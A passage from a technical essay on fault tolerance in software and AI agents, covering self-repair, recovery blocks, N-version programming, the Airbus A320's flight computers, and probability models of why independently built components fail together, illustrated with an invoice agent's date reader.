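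ClearView enforces what was normal, which may not be correct. For the exploit that produced a negative text length, the developers' fix logged an error and abandoned the operation, whereas ClearView's patch set the length to one and carried on. Carrying on like this is acceptable in a browser under attack, where the alternative is a crash, but it would be dangerous in a program that calculates payments. ClearView also can't respond to wrong results that don't trigger its monitors.

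Other patch generators use tests to define correct behaviour. In *Automatic Program Repair with Evolutionary Computation*, Weimer, Forrest and colleagues search for source-code changes that make a failing test pass while a few other tests continue to pass. Such a patch can still break anything the tests don't cover. Keromytis recommends trying each patch on an isolated copy of the program, using past inputs as well as the one that caused the failure. An administrator can then inspect the results before deciding whether to install the patch.

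### When the faulty component has to correct itself

Most of these repairs rely on the component that made the error to correct it. This works if the component can do the task but not reliably, or if it lacked information that a hint can supply. It works badly if the error comes from something the component consistently gets wrong.

Zhao and colleagues describe a banking agent that had to deposit a $25 check before closing an account. The agent left out the amount, so the deposit failed and it couldn't close the account. When asked to diagnose its failure, the agent blamed the account information and repeated the same faulty call. This seems to be common on long tasks, since agents using Reflexion repaired no more banking failures than agents that simply retried.

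A diagnosis from outside the agent helps, but the evidence behind it matters. When Zhao and colleagues removed the detector that learned from successful runs, AgentTether's repair rate on banking tasks fell from 59.0% to 27.7%, barely above blind retry. A second model still wrote the diagnosis, so using a second model was evidently not enough by itself.

Even when a diagnosis is correct, the original model still has to act on it. This may be why Dubey's agents often failed even when the hint contained the right total, and why Zhao and colleagues' agents drifted from their instructions. In Sentry, the same model also decides whether something has gone wrong and whether the repair has worked, so it may miss its own mistakes at every stage. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet studied using separate models for these roles. ClearView avoids this problem because its patches force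 a value to change whether or not the rest of the program would have corrected it.

The invoice agent's date reader can't correct itself. It follows a fixed rule, so it returns the same wrong date after a retry or a rollback. It also can't use feedback about a failed check, because it accepts only an invoice as input.

A repair can still succeed if another of the agent's existing components makes the correction. The language model that plans the agent's work can correct the date from the delivery note if the clerk directs it there in the hint. If the clerk only asks it to check the date, the model may call the reader again, get the same wrong answer and report the date as confirmed.

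The agent could store the successful correction as a lesson to compare this supplier's invoice dates with its delivery notes. That would prevent many late and early payments, but it wouldn't help with invoices for services, which have no delivery note. If the agent applied the lesson to other suppliers, it might wrongly change the date of an invoice that a supplier had legitimately sent a month after delivery.

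Patching the reader to treat the first number as the day would fix all 132 dates a year that it gets wrong for this supplier, but it would introduce 132 wrong dates a year for every supplier who writes the month first. A narrower patch could apply the change to this supplier only, but the reader would make the same mistake with the next new supplier who writes the day first.

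## Replacing a component with a different one

The invoice agent needs a date reader that doesn't use the old one's month-first rule. Xu noted in *Fault-Tolerant Software* (1999) that copying a component doesn't protect against mistakes in its design, so another copy of the old reader wouldn't help.

Since the 1970s, engineers have developed three main schemes for using diverse versions: recovery blocks, N-version programming and N self-checking programming. The schemes differ in when each version runs and how the adjudicator selects an output. These choices determine which faults a scheme can mask so that the system still delivers a correct result.

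### Recovery blocks: one version at a time

The recovery block in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978) was meant to deal with errors caused by leftover design faults as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) traces the idea to the original 1975 version of that paper.

A recovery block combines several versions of a component with one acceptance test. The preferred version is the primary, and the others, which are usually less efficient, are the alternates. Alsarraj (2025), in *Software Fault Tolerant*, describes a control program, the executive, that manages them. It works as follows:

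1. The executive saves the program's state.
2. It runs the primary and applies the acceptance test to the result.
3. If the result passes, the executive discards the saved state and the program continues.
4. If the result fails, the executive restores the saved state and runs the next alternate from there.
5. If no alternate passes, the whole block has failed, and the surrounding program has to respond safely.

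Many real-time systems add a watchdog timer, so that a version that takes too long also counts as failed.

A recovery block for the invoice agent could look like this:

```
ensure    the date is not in the future and at most three weeks old
by        the month-first reader
else by   the country-based reader
else      ask the clerk
```

Suppose an invoice dated 04/03/2026, meaning 4 March, arrives on 9 March. The month-first reader returns 3 April, which fails the test because it is in the future. The executive restores the saved state and runs the country-based reader, which returns 4 March and passes. If invoices arrive within three weeks of their date, the test catches every date that the month-first reader gets wrong. Invoices that arrive later go to the clerk even when both readers are right.

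A recovery block masks a fault only if the acceptance test detects it and one of the alternates doesn't share it. According to Powell and colleagues, recovery blocks fail mainly because two versions, or a version and the acceptance test, have related faults. For example, a programmer who believed that all suppliers write the month first might write a test that compares the month with the first number on the invoice. If a supplier who writes the day first dated an invoice 4/3, this test would accept 3 April and reject the correct date, 4 March.

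Some tasks allow a strong test that works for any method. For example, a program can check a square root by squaring it, however it calculated the root. Other tests have to be weaker because an alternate provides a reduced service. Shrivastava and Akinpelu, in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*, point out that the acceptance test can't be stricter than the weakest alternate allows. Suppose the invoice agent's last alternate uses the day the invoice arrived as its answer. A test that looks for the date's digits on the invoice would reject this answer, so the shared test has to leave that check out. They suggest putting the stricter check inside the primary, where it can't reject an alternate's result.

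Johnson warns in *Software Design Techniques* that recovery blocks become complicated if the failed module has already acted on equipment it controls. Messages between processes cause a related problem, which Randell and Xu call the domino effect. If one process rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver has acted on a message that the sender no longer has a record of. The receiver must then roll back too, perhaps past messages of its own, and a single error can push every process back to its starting point. In Randell's solution, the "conversation", the processes save their states together, and all of them must pass their tests before any continues.

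### N-version programming: a vote among all versions

In N-version programming, every version processes the same input and the adjudicator takes a vote on the outputs. Perino (2014) explains in *A Self-Healing Framework for General Software Systems* that the versions run in parallel, whereas a recovery block runs them in sequence. A majority vote among 2*f* + 1 versions masks *f* wrong ones, such as one out of three, provided that the correct versions all give the same output.

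Voting among versions doesn't require a test for correct answers, and the system loses no time rolling back and retrying. But every version uses computing power on every input. An outvoted version may also keep a wrong internal state and fail on later inputs, so the system has to correct that state or stop counting the version's vote.

The system that controls rail traffic at Rome's Termini station uses this approach. Powell and colleagues describe its three computer sections, which decide by majority vote. Separate teams wrote their application software in different languages and encoded the data differently. If the system declares one section failed, a self-checking hardware device excludes it.

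The invoice agent could take a majority vote among the month-first reader, the country-based reader and a third reader that infers the order of day and month from a supplier's earlier invoices. For 04/03/2026, the last two return 4 March and outvote the first. But if the supplier is new and has no country on record, all three might fall back on the month-first rule and agree on 3 April. The vote is therefore less useful the more often the readers fail on the same invoices.

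### N self-checking programming and the Airbus A320

N self-checking programming uses at least two units that each check their own work. A unit contains either one version with an acceptance test or two versions whose outputs it compares. The units run in parallel, but only one supplies the result at a time. If it detects an error in its output, it withdraws and another takes over. In a unit with two versions, one can be simpler than the other. According to Powell and colleagues, the simpler version may calculate the result less accurately, or work backwards from the result to the input.

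Each flight-control computer on the Airbus A320 checks itself using a control lane and a monitor lane. Each lane has its own processor, memory and power supply, and the two run separately designed programs. Both lanes calculate the same outputs from the same inputs, but only the control lane moves the aircraft's control surfaces. If the lanes' results diverge, the computer disconnects its output.

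Four of these computers can control the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose. Two are Elevator and Aileron Computers (ELACs) and two are Spoiler and Elevator Computers (SECs). Different manufacturers built the two types, using different processors. Since each type runs two programs, there are four different pitch-control programs.

The computer in charge regularly sends the others a message to confirm that it is working. If it fails, the next computer in a fixed order takes over. All four have been processing sensor data and running the control calculations, so the new one can take control immediately and without a noticeable jerk.

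A disagreement between lanes doesn't show which one is wrong, so the computer shuts down both. The A320 can tolerate this because it has three other computers, and a limited manual backup in case all four fail. The two ELACs run the same programs, so a persistent design fault could shut down both of them on the same input. The aircraft would still have the SECs, whereas Ariane 5 had only its identical pair.

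| | Recovery blocks | N-version programming | N self-checking programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs | The primary, then alternates only if needed | All versions | All units, with one in charge |
| Adjudicator | Acceptance test | Vote | Acceptance test or comparison inside each unit |
| State after a failure | The executive restores a saved state | The other versions keep their own states | The next unit continues from its own state |
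| Faults masked | Those that the test detects and an alternate doesn't share | Those that affect only a minority of versions | Those that a unit detects in itself and another unit doesn't share |
| Main causes of failure | Related faults in two versions, or in a version and the test | Related faults in several versions, and precision problems in the vote | Self-checks that miss errors |

### Diverse agents and identical copies

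Huhns, Holderfield and Zavala Gutierrez, in *Robust Software Via Agent-Based Redundancy*, applied diversity to software agents. They collected ordinary algorithms by different programmers and put each one inside a wrapper, a layer of software that let it negotiate with the others as an agent. The wrapper contained only external information about its algorithm, such as the data types it accepted and its speed, so the same wrapper worked for every algorithm. Four of the algorithms sorted data, and 25 others reversed a list.

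Huhns and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which result to use. In one, the agents chose before doing the work. Each agent that could handle the data announced its expected speed, and the fastest one did the job. This worked for sorting; when the data consisted of names, for example, the job went to the only agent that could sort text. It worked badly for reversing lists, because programs that did nothing or crashed finished quickest, so the agents chose them over programs that worked.

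The other way was to vote after the agents had done the work. The system ran several randomly chosen agents and used the most common result. Huhns and colleagues report four such tests, each with three list-reversing agents. In one test an agent returned its list unchanged, and in another an agent crashed, but the other two agents outvoted the faulty one both times, so all four final results were correct.

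Huhns and colleagues conclude that several algorithms give better results than any one alone, but the voting tests are too few to show this. Ten of the twelve runs were correct, and a single reliable program would also have got all four lists right. Showing a gain would have required measuring how often each program failed and comparing the vote with the best program. The tests are better evidence that an operator shouldn't choose a replacement by speed alone.

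AWDRAT, a prototype from the 2000s for keeping programs working after an attack, also chooses before doing the work, but it takes the risk of failure into account. It estimates the probability that an attacker has corrupted each file or other resource, then selects the method with the highest expected net benefit:

expected net benefit = *p* × benefit − cost of resources − (1 − *p*) × cost of failure

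Here, *p* is the probability that everything the method needs is uncorrupted. In AWDRAT's main example, a program can load images with a fast library that is vulnerable to malformed files, or with a safer one that is slower and sometimes produces poorer images. Suppose the fast library has a benefit of 10, a resource cost of 1 and a failure cost of 50. At *p* = 0.99, its net benefit is 8.4. If the safer library has a net benefit of 4.4, AWDRAT uses the fast one. If a suspicious image reduces *p* to 0.8 for the fast library, its net benefit falls to −3 and AWDRAT switches to the safer one.

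AWDRAT's developers tested this choice with nine simulated attacks through image files, and the program recovered every time. However, they had built the attacks to act only through the fast library, so switching away from it was certain to avoid them. They also found few natural alternatives of this kind in the program they were protecting, which limits the usefulness of an algorithm for choosing among them.

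Identical copies are much easier to obtain. In *Towards Autonomic Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Systems*, Almeida, Briot and colleagues built a system that automatically copies an agent onto several machines. All the copies process every message in active replication, while in passive replication only one does, and it periodically sends its state to the others so that one of them can take over.

Copying every agent everywhere would use too much computing power, so Almeida and colleagues gave priority to the agents whose failure would do the most harm, judging by each agent's planned actions. They tested this on simulated assistants for air traffic controllers, with ten machine failures a minute. The agents completed about 80%, weighted by importance, of what they would have completed without failures, and managing the copies added less than 4% to the computing time.

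This system handles crashes, in which an agent stops producing output. Almeida and colleagues state that replication does not address design faults. If an agent gave a controller wrong advice because of a persistent fault, its active copies would give the same advice. A passive copy would receive any wrong data the original had stored.

### Replacing a single operation or tool

An operator can sometimes replace a single operation instead of a whole component. Software libraries often provide several ways to do the same thing, perhaps because developers kept an old function for compatibility or added a faster one for short lists. Perino calls this intrinsic redundancy, as opposed to redundancy that designers add deliberately. In *Automatic Recovery from Runtime Failures*, Carzaniga, Gorla and colleagues found 135 equivalences between operations in 12 classes (units of code) of JodaTime, a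 library for handling dates and times. They caution that swapping equivalent operations achieves nothing if both run the same underlying code.

One fault in the JodaTime library involved daylight saving time. In São Paulo, the clocks went forward at midnight on 16 October 2011, so the day began at 01:00. One way of getting the start of the day from the library produced 00:00, a time that didn't exist that day, and caused an error. At least two other ways worked.

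Carzaniga and colleagues designed a system called ARMOR to make such substitutions automatically. Before a program runs code that uses the library, ARMOR saves the program's state. If the code fails, ARMOR restores the state, substitutes an equivalent operation and runs the code again. It tries the substitutes that have worked most often first, and continues until one works or none are left. This is essentially a recovery block whose alternates already exist, although someone has to list the equivalent operations for each library.

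For each of the three real JodaTime faults that Carzaniga and colleagues examined, ARMOR found a working substitute for the faulty code. They then inserted small faults into two libraries and ran four applications that used those libraries. ARMOR restored the correct final output in 185 of 633 cases (29%), ranging from 19% for an e-book converter to 48% for a program that groups search results. When nothing failed, the applications took 2% to 194% longer to run with ARMOR.

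The 633 cases exclude another 95 in which an inserted fault caused an endless loop or a wrong output that no check detected. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate to 25%. In all but three of the 633 cases, the program produced an error that ARMOR could respond to. The invoice agent's date reader produces no error when it returns 3 April for 4 March, so ARMOR would leave it running.

Data diversity is a related method that takes less effort. Powell and colleagues explain that it keeps the same software but slightly changes the input to try to avoid the rare values that trigger a fault. By the definitions used here, this is a repair. It wouldn't help the date reader either, since moving an invoice's date by a day usually leaves the day and month just as easy to confuse.

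In agents built on language models, the replaceable part is often a tool. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a router that represents tools as points in a network and gives each connection a weight. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm to choose the tools along the path with the lowest total weight. When a tool fails, the router sets the weights of that tool's connections to infinity and calculates a new path from the current step. For example, an agent normally processes a refund through the payment provider Stripe and confirms it by email. If both fail, the router switches to Razorpay, another provider, and a text message. It calls the language model only if no path is left, to choose a more modest goal.

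Bholani compared three designs in 19 scenarios.

| Design | Scenarios handled correctly | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 19 | 9 |
| Agent that consults the model at every step | 19 | 123 |
| Fixed workflow with a fallback for each single failure | 16 | 0 |

The fixed workflow failed when several tools were down at once, and it skipped steps without reporting an error. The router made fewer model calls than the agent that consulted the model at every step, but it handled no more scenarios correctly. Both the tools and the language model were simulated, so the results confirm that the routing logic works but are only weak evidence of how it would handle real outages. Bholani didn't test tools that return wrong data, and the router as described would keep using them.

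Switching tools can also repeat an action. If a payment provider pays a supplier but the confirmation gets lost, retrying through a different provider would pay the supplier twice, because the second provider has no record of the first payment's unique number.

### What makes replacement difficult

A replacement has to accept the same inputs as the old component and return outputs that the rest of the agent interprets correctly. For example, the invoice agent's new reader needs the supplier's country, which the old one never used, so someone has to write an adapter to look it up. If the new reader returned the date as "04/03/2026", the scheduler would have to interpret the digits again and might repeat the original mistake. Two components may also be equivalent for only some inputs. In JodaTime, two of the date-reading functions are interchangeable only if the text doesn't include a time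 of day.

Even a replacement that fits perfectly may do a different job. In Bholani's content-moderation scenarios, an agent that loses its image classifier can still complete its task by judging a post from its text and the user's history, but it no longer checks the image.

The new component may also need data that the old one has corrupted. LibreTexts' *All-Or-Nothing Atomicity I* describes the ideal case, in which a system detects a failure and stops before writing any corrupted data to disk. The designer can then usually trust the disk and discard only what was in working memory. The invoice agent's date reader, however, may have written wrong dates to the records for months. The A320's spare computers avoid this problem by building their own state from sensor data. An agent can do something similar if it keeps its original inputs and recalculates everything else.

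Recalculating can't undo actions already taken. Huhns and colleagues recommend compensation for these, which is a further action that offsets the first, such as asking a supplier to refund a duplicate payment.

Correct versions can also disagree. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for invoices of €1,000 or more, and an invoice for $1,200 arrives when a euro costs $1.20. One version divides 1,200 by 1.20 and gets €1,000.00. Another multiplies by a rounded rate of 0.8333 and gets €999.96. Both amounts are accurate enough, but one version sends the invoice to a manager and the other pays it. Engineers call this the consistent comparison problem. It can make a self-checking pair shut down when neither version is faulty, or make a voting system exclude a correct version.

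Allowing a small tolerance in the vote doesn't help, because the adjudicator is comparing two different decisions, not two similar amounts. Rounding to the nearest euro before applying the rule would fix this example, but the versions could then disagree about amounts close to €999.50. It is more reliable for the versions to agree on the converted amount before any of them applies the rule. Powell and colleagues note that the common specification must state when the adjudicator decides and on what data. But each extra point of agreement leaves developers less freedom to design the versions differently.

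A fault in the adjudicator can make the system fail however many correct versions it has. Huhns and colleagues had plenty of programs that reversed lists correctly, but their selection rule favoured speed and chose broken ones. Keeping the adjudicator short reduces the risk. Xu cites an estimate that even the best software has one or two faults per 20,000 lines of code. At that rate, a 200-line adjudicator would have at most about a 2% chance of containing a fault. However, even a short adjudicator can have a bad selection rule, which may take up only one line.

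Diverse versions are also expensive to build and maintain. Huhns and colleagues assume that N versions cost N times as much as one. Powell and colleagues cite lower figures from a real fault-tolerant system, where the extra cost was 42% to 71%. These figures cover the work from functional specification to system testing, but not maintenance. Whenever the specification changes, developers have to update every version.

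A spare that rarely runs can stop working unnoticed, for instance because a password has expired or suppliers have started using a new file format. Bholani proposes checking every 5 to 30 seconds that each tool responds, but hasn't tested this, and a tool that responds may still give wrong answers. Regularly running the spare on real inputs and comparing its answers with the active component's is more informative. For the invoice agent, a sample of each week's invoices would probably be enough.

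### Replacing the invoice agent's date reader

Suppose the clerk decides on 10 April 2026 to install the country-based reader. The clerk first suspends payments. The agent can keep receiving invoices as long as it only stores them. Some payment instructions may already be on their way to the bank, so the clerk waits until the bank has confirmed or rejected each of them. If any other payments are urgent, the clerk makes them by hand and records them.

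The clerk then has to restore a correct state. The clerk saves a full copy of the current state as evidence and keeps the original invoices and the bank's confirmations. The agent will have to recalculate the invoice dates and the payment schedule. Going back to a checkpoint from before the old reader was installed would remove its wrong dates, but also the record of every payment since then. The clerk also removes earlier workarounds, because an instruction to swap the day and month for this supplier would now make correct dates wrong.

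The clerk then starts the new reader with its adapter, but without any connection to the scheduler or the bank. The reader follows fixed rules, so a test can cover every date in the year with 365 invoices from a supplier who writes the day first and 365 from one who writes the month first. Each set includes 132 ambiguous dates. A few more test invoices should come from a supplier with no country on record, for which the reader should refer ambiguous dates to the clerk instead of guessing.

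Real invoices have layouts and scanning errors that the test invoices lack, so the clerk also tests the new reader on 300 randomly chosen past invoices. The clerk has to get the correct dates from delivery notes or the suppliers, because the agent's records contain the old reader's mistakes. If the new reader gets all 300 right, its error rate on similar invoices is probably below 1%. A reader that misread 1% of invoices would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

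Once the new reader has passed, it rereads every invoice that the old one processed. The agent rebuilds the payment schedule and leaves out invoices that the bank's confirmations show as paid. The invoice from 4 March, which the agent had scheduled for 3 May, was due on 3 April. It is already a week late, so the agent pays it as soon as the clerk allows payments to resume.

For the first few weeks, the old reader can keep running without affecting payments. The two readers should agree on every invoice from suppliers who write the month first, so the clerk should investigate any disagreement on those invoices. After that, the old reader could be kept as a spare in case the new one fails. While the spare was in use, the clerk would have to check every ambiguous date by hand, or about 36% of invoices if their dates are spread evenly over the year.

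## Why independently built components fail together: the probability models

To calculate the value of a spare date reader, an operator needs the probability that both readers fail on the same invoice.

The simplest estimate assumes that versions fail independently, so if two versions each fail with probability *p*, both fail on the same input with probability *p*². For example, two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million.

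If versions failed independently, testers could save a great deal of testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that a tester needs about 4,600 inputs in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails at most once in a thousand inputs. Demonstrating at most one failure in a million directly would take a thousand times as many, about 4.6 million. With independence, a few thousand tests of each version would support roughly the same claim.

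Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe early authors who wrote of independent teams building independent versions that would fail independently. This use of "independent" encouraged the hope that separately built versions would fail independently, but the word has a formal definition only when applied to failures. Two teams can work without any contact and still write programs that fail on the same inputs.

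### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee worked out why independently built programs fail together while at NASA's Langley Research Center. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), they start from all the programs that developers might write for a given specification. They model developing a version as drawing one of these programs at random, because nobody knows in advance which one a team will produce.

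For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on *x*. Later authors call θ the difficulty function. For date readers, θ is close to zero for 25/03/2026 and much higher for the ambiguous 04/03/2026.

The probability that two versions fail together follows in three steps:

1. Average θ over all inputs, weighting each input by how often it occurs. This average, E[θ], is the probability that one version fails on a randomly chosen input, so it equals *p*.
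2. Take a single input *x* and two versions whose teams had no contact. Neither team's mistakes affect the other's, so both versions fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)².
3. Average θ(*x*)² over all inputs in the same way, which gives E[θ²].

The variance of θ, written Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. By definition it equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

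The first term is the *p*² of the simple estimate. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, the average probability that two versions fail together is higher than *p*², even though the teams worked in complete isolation.

Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. But when both are tossed under the same condition, the probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than 0.5² = 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

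Versions that almost never fail still don't fail independently if they have trouble with the same few inputs. Failures are independent when every input is equally hard, even if the versions fail on a tenth of all inputs.

### How much of the gain disappears

Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0.0001 on the rest. One version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001², or about 0.0001.

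| | Probability of failure | Improvement over one version |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.0011 | |
| Pair, if failures were independent | 0.0000012 | About 910 times |
| Pair, with varying difficulty | 0.0001 | 11 times |
| Two-out-of-three vote, if failures were independent | 0.0000036 | About 300 times |
| Two-out-of-three vote, with varying difficulty | 0.00028 | 3.9 times |

The pair is still well worth having, but an operator who assumed independence would overestimate its benefit by a factor of more than 80. About 91% of a version's failures occur on the hard 1% of inputs. When one version fails, the input is therefore probably a hard one, and the other version has about a 9% chance of failing too, compared with 0.11% on an input chosen at random.

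The pair in this table fails only if both versions fail. That is realistic for a nuclear protection system in which either of two channels can shut down the reactor. In other systems, it requires an adjudicator that can recognise the correct output. Majority voting among three versions doesn't require one, but the vote fails if at least two versions fail. On an input of difficulty θ, this happens with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is nearly three times the pair's θ² when θ is small.

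Adding versions reduces failures more slowly than it would if versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated this for a case in which no version fails on about 99% of inputs, and at most a tenth of versions fail on any other input. A single version fails with probability 0.0002. Getting the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes 17 because some inputs are harder than others.

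Voting can reduce reliability on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 60% of versions get an input wrong, a vote among three versions gets it wrong 64.8% of the time, and a vote among more versions fails more often. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting improves reliability on average if no input causes more than half of the versions to fail. A low average failure rate does not guarantee this improvement. For example, if most programmers wrongly assume that suppliers write the month first, adding more independently written date readers to a vote makes the wrong date more likely to win.

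### A second method with different hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to versions that come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions developed by different methods, for instance with different programming languages or different kinds of testing. Method A has one difficulty function, θA, and method B has another, θB. On a single input, versions from isolated teams both fail with probability θA(*x*)θB(*x*). Averaging over inputs gives:

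P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for method B. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so versions built by different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose that method B is exactly as reliable as method A but finds a different 1% of inputs hard. Each hard input now has a difficulty of 0.1 for one method and only 0.0001 for the other. The two versions fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.98 × 0.0001², or about 0.0000002. This is about a sixth of the value for independent failures. The result depends heavily on how many hard inputs the methods share:

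| Share of method A's hard inputs that are also hard for method B | Both fail | Improvement over one version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002 | About 5,200 times |
| 1% | 0.0000012 | About 910 times |
| 10% | 0.00001 | About 110 times |
| 50% | 0.00005 | 22 times |
| All | 0.0001 | 11 times |

If two components each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, 1% of the inputs on which one fails will also make the other fail. Both then fail together 100 times less often than either fails alone. If they share a tenth of their failures instead, that improvement falls to a factor of 10. A negative covariance would make joint failures rarer than independence predicts, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming one in a real application, and they expect the covariance to be positive in most.

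Forced diversity, which means requiring teams to use different methods, can be worthwhile even if the covariance is positive. Because (θA − θB)² can't be negative, θAθB is never more than the average of θA² and θB². So the average joint failure rate of a mixed pair is no higher than the mean of the rates for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions. If those two rates are equal, a mixed pair is on average at least as reliable as either same-method pair.

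Littlewood and Miller also showed how to divide methods among the versions in a larger system where one correct version is enough. With five versions and three equally good methods, building two versions by method A, two by B and one by C is better than building three by A and one each by B and C.

They found no equally simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, where using different methods can make failure more likely. Suppose three separate groups of inputs each make up 1% of the total. Reader A fails on groups 1 and 2, reader B on groups 2 and 3, and reader C on groups 1 and 3. Each reader fails on 2% of inputs, but two of the three readers fail on every group, so the vote fails on 3%, compared with 2% for three copies of reader A.

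### From the average pair to the pair in hand

All these formulas describe averages over the versions that teams might have written. An operator has two particular versions, whose failures may overlap much more or much less than average.

In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, developers can produce only four different programs. Programs 2 and 3 fail on the same inputs as each other, while program 4 fails on an input that the others handle correctly. One randomly developed program fails with probability 0.58%, and two fail together with probability 0.37%. Yet no actual pair has a joint failure rate of 0.37%:

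| What the two teams produce | Probability | Both fail on |
|---|---|---|
| Program 4 and any other program | 42% | No inputs |
| Two programs that are each either 2 or 3 | 36% | 0.85% of inputs |
| Program 1, and either 2 or 3 | 12% | 0.45% of inputs |
| Program 4 twice | 9% | 0.05% of inputs |
| Program 1 twice | 1% | 0.55% of inputs |

The most likely outcome is that the two versions never fail together, but more than a third of the time, the second version adds nothing. Only testing both versions on the same inputs can show which kind of pair one has.

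*Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) shows how little the models can predict about joint failures. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 inputs, they could fail together as rarely as once in ten million inputs or as often as once in 10,000, which would make the second version useless.

They also warn against assuming that an improvement measured on one project will carry over to another. In the earlier example, the pair was 11 times better than one version. Suppose better development makes each version fail a tenth as often. If it does this by making every input ten times easier, the pair is now 110 times better than one version. If it instead makes the hard inputs ten times rarer but no easier, and the other inputs ten times easier, the pair is still only 11 times better.

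To predict the result for a new project, developers would need to estimate θ, which takes many separately written versions of the same program. Until recently, producing that many versions was affordable only in experiments, but language models have made it cheaper. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) requested up to 2,000 programs from each of 14 language models for each specification and analysed them with both difficulty models.

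### Other assumptions behind the formulas

The pair calculations assume a perfect adjudicator. Suppose a system runs a version that fails with probability 0.0011 and switches to the spare when an acceptance test rejects the output. If the test misses 5% of wrong outputs, the missed outputs alone cause failures with probability 0.000055. With an ordinary spare, this adds about half to the joint failure rate of 0.0001. With the ideal spare from a different method, it far exceeds the joint failure rate of 0.0000002, and the improvement over one version falls from about 5,200 times to about 20. Past a certain point, better acceptance tests therefore reduce failures more than a more diverse spare does.

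The formulas can overstate the risk of an undetected error because they count a joint failure whenever both versions are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. A system that compares two date readers and refers any disagreement to a clerk would catch those cases.

The formulas also require knowing the input profile, meaning how often each input occurs. If the invoice agent's company takes on suppliers from a new country and the share of hard inputs rises from 1% to 5%, a single version and a pair both fail about five times as often, even with the same software. An attacker who can choose the inputs could send only hard ones.

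Finally, both models assume that the teams work in perfect isolation. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, consider this unlikely in practice, because developers often have a similar education, use the same reference books and receive the same corrections to the specification. Isolation isn't always best either, because a correction sent to every team removes a likely cause of shared faults, though it may also lead all of them to see the problem in the same way.

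This is a trade-off, because the probability that both versions fail is the probability that one fails multiplied by the probability that the other fails when the first does. A correction that halves each version's failure rate is worthwhile unless it more than doubles that second probability. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because isolating the teams would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps prevent errors in the requirements. Salako and Strigini object that this treats the choice as all or nothing, when diverse versions from teams that communicate might be better than either versions built in complete isolation or a single version.

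*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the original models describe versions at one moment, whereas debugging makes each version more reliable and may make the versions less diverse. If two date readers are tested on the same invoices, their developers will fix the faults that those invoices reveal. Both readers may still fail on the kinds of invoice that the test set lacked.

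### What to look for in a spare

A spare takes over after the main component has failed, so it mostly receives inputs that were hard for that component. The probability that the spare fails given that the main component has failed is E[θAθB] divided by E[θA]. In the example, this is about 9% for a spare built by the same method and 0.02% for one for which a different 1% of inputs are hard.

This can make a less reliable component the better spare. Suppose method B produces versions that fail half the time on the 1% of inputs that are hard for them, but only once in 10,000 on everything else. Such a version fails with probability 0.0051, nearly five times as often as one built by method A. As a spare for an A version, it fails in only about 0.06% of the cases where it takes over. It would be a poor permanent replacement, because it would then have to process its own hard inputs too.

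Using a different method doesn't guarantee a better backup. Littlewood and colleagues warn that versions built with a second method may fail most often on other inputs and still do badly on the inputs that are hard for the first. If versions built with method A failed on 10% of A's hard inputs and versions built with method B failed on 12% of them, a second A version would be the better backup, regardless of which inputs were hardest for B.

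An operator rarely knows how difficult each input is but can often sort inputs into classes and test each version on every class. Suppose that 5% of invoices come from suppliers with no country on record. Two date readers each misread 20% of these and 0.1% of the others, so each misreads about 1.1% overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives a joint failure rate of about one in 8,300. Multiplying within each class and then averaging gives 0.05 × 0.2² + 0.95 × 0.001², or about one in 500.

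Even this figure is probably too optimistic, because some invoices within a class are harder than others. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat such a figure as an upper limit on the reliability anyone should claim. If both readers fail on exactly the same invoices, the joint failure rate is 1.1% and the spare does not improve reliability.

An operator often doesn't know which of two methods is more reliable for the task. A mixed pair is then the safer choice, because on average its components fail together no more often than those of the worse same-method pair. Popov and colleagues also found that forcing diversity performs well in the worst case when developers can't predict how reliable each method will be.

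The same reasoning applies when the replacement is a person. Littlewood and colleagues note that similar mathematics describes different people making the same mistake on the same task. A clerk who sees only "04/03/2026" on an invoice from an unknown supplier has little more information than the date-reading components about whether it means 4 March or 3 April. If the clerk also sees the delivery note, the same invoices are no longer hard for both.

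## How often diverse programs have failed together in experiments

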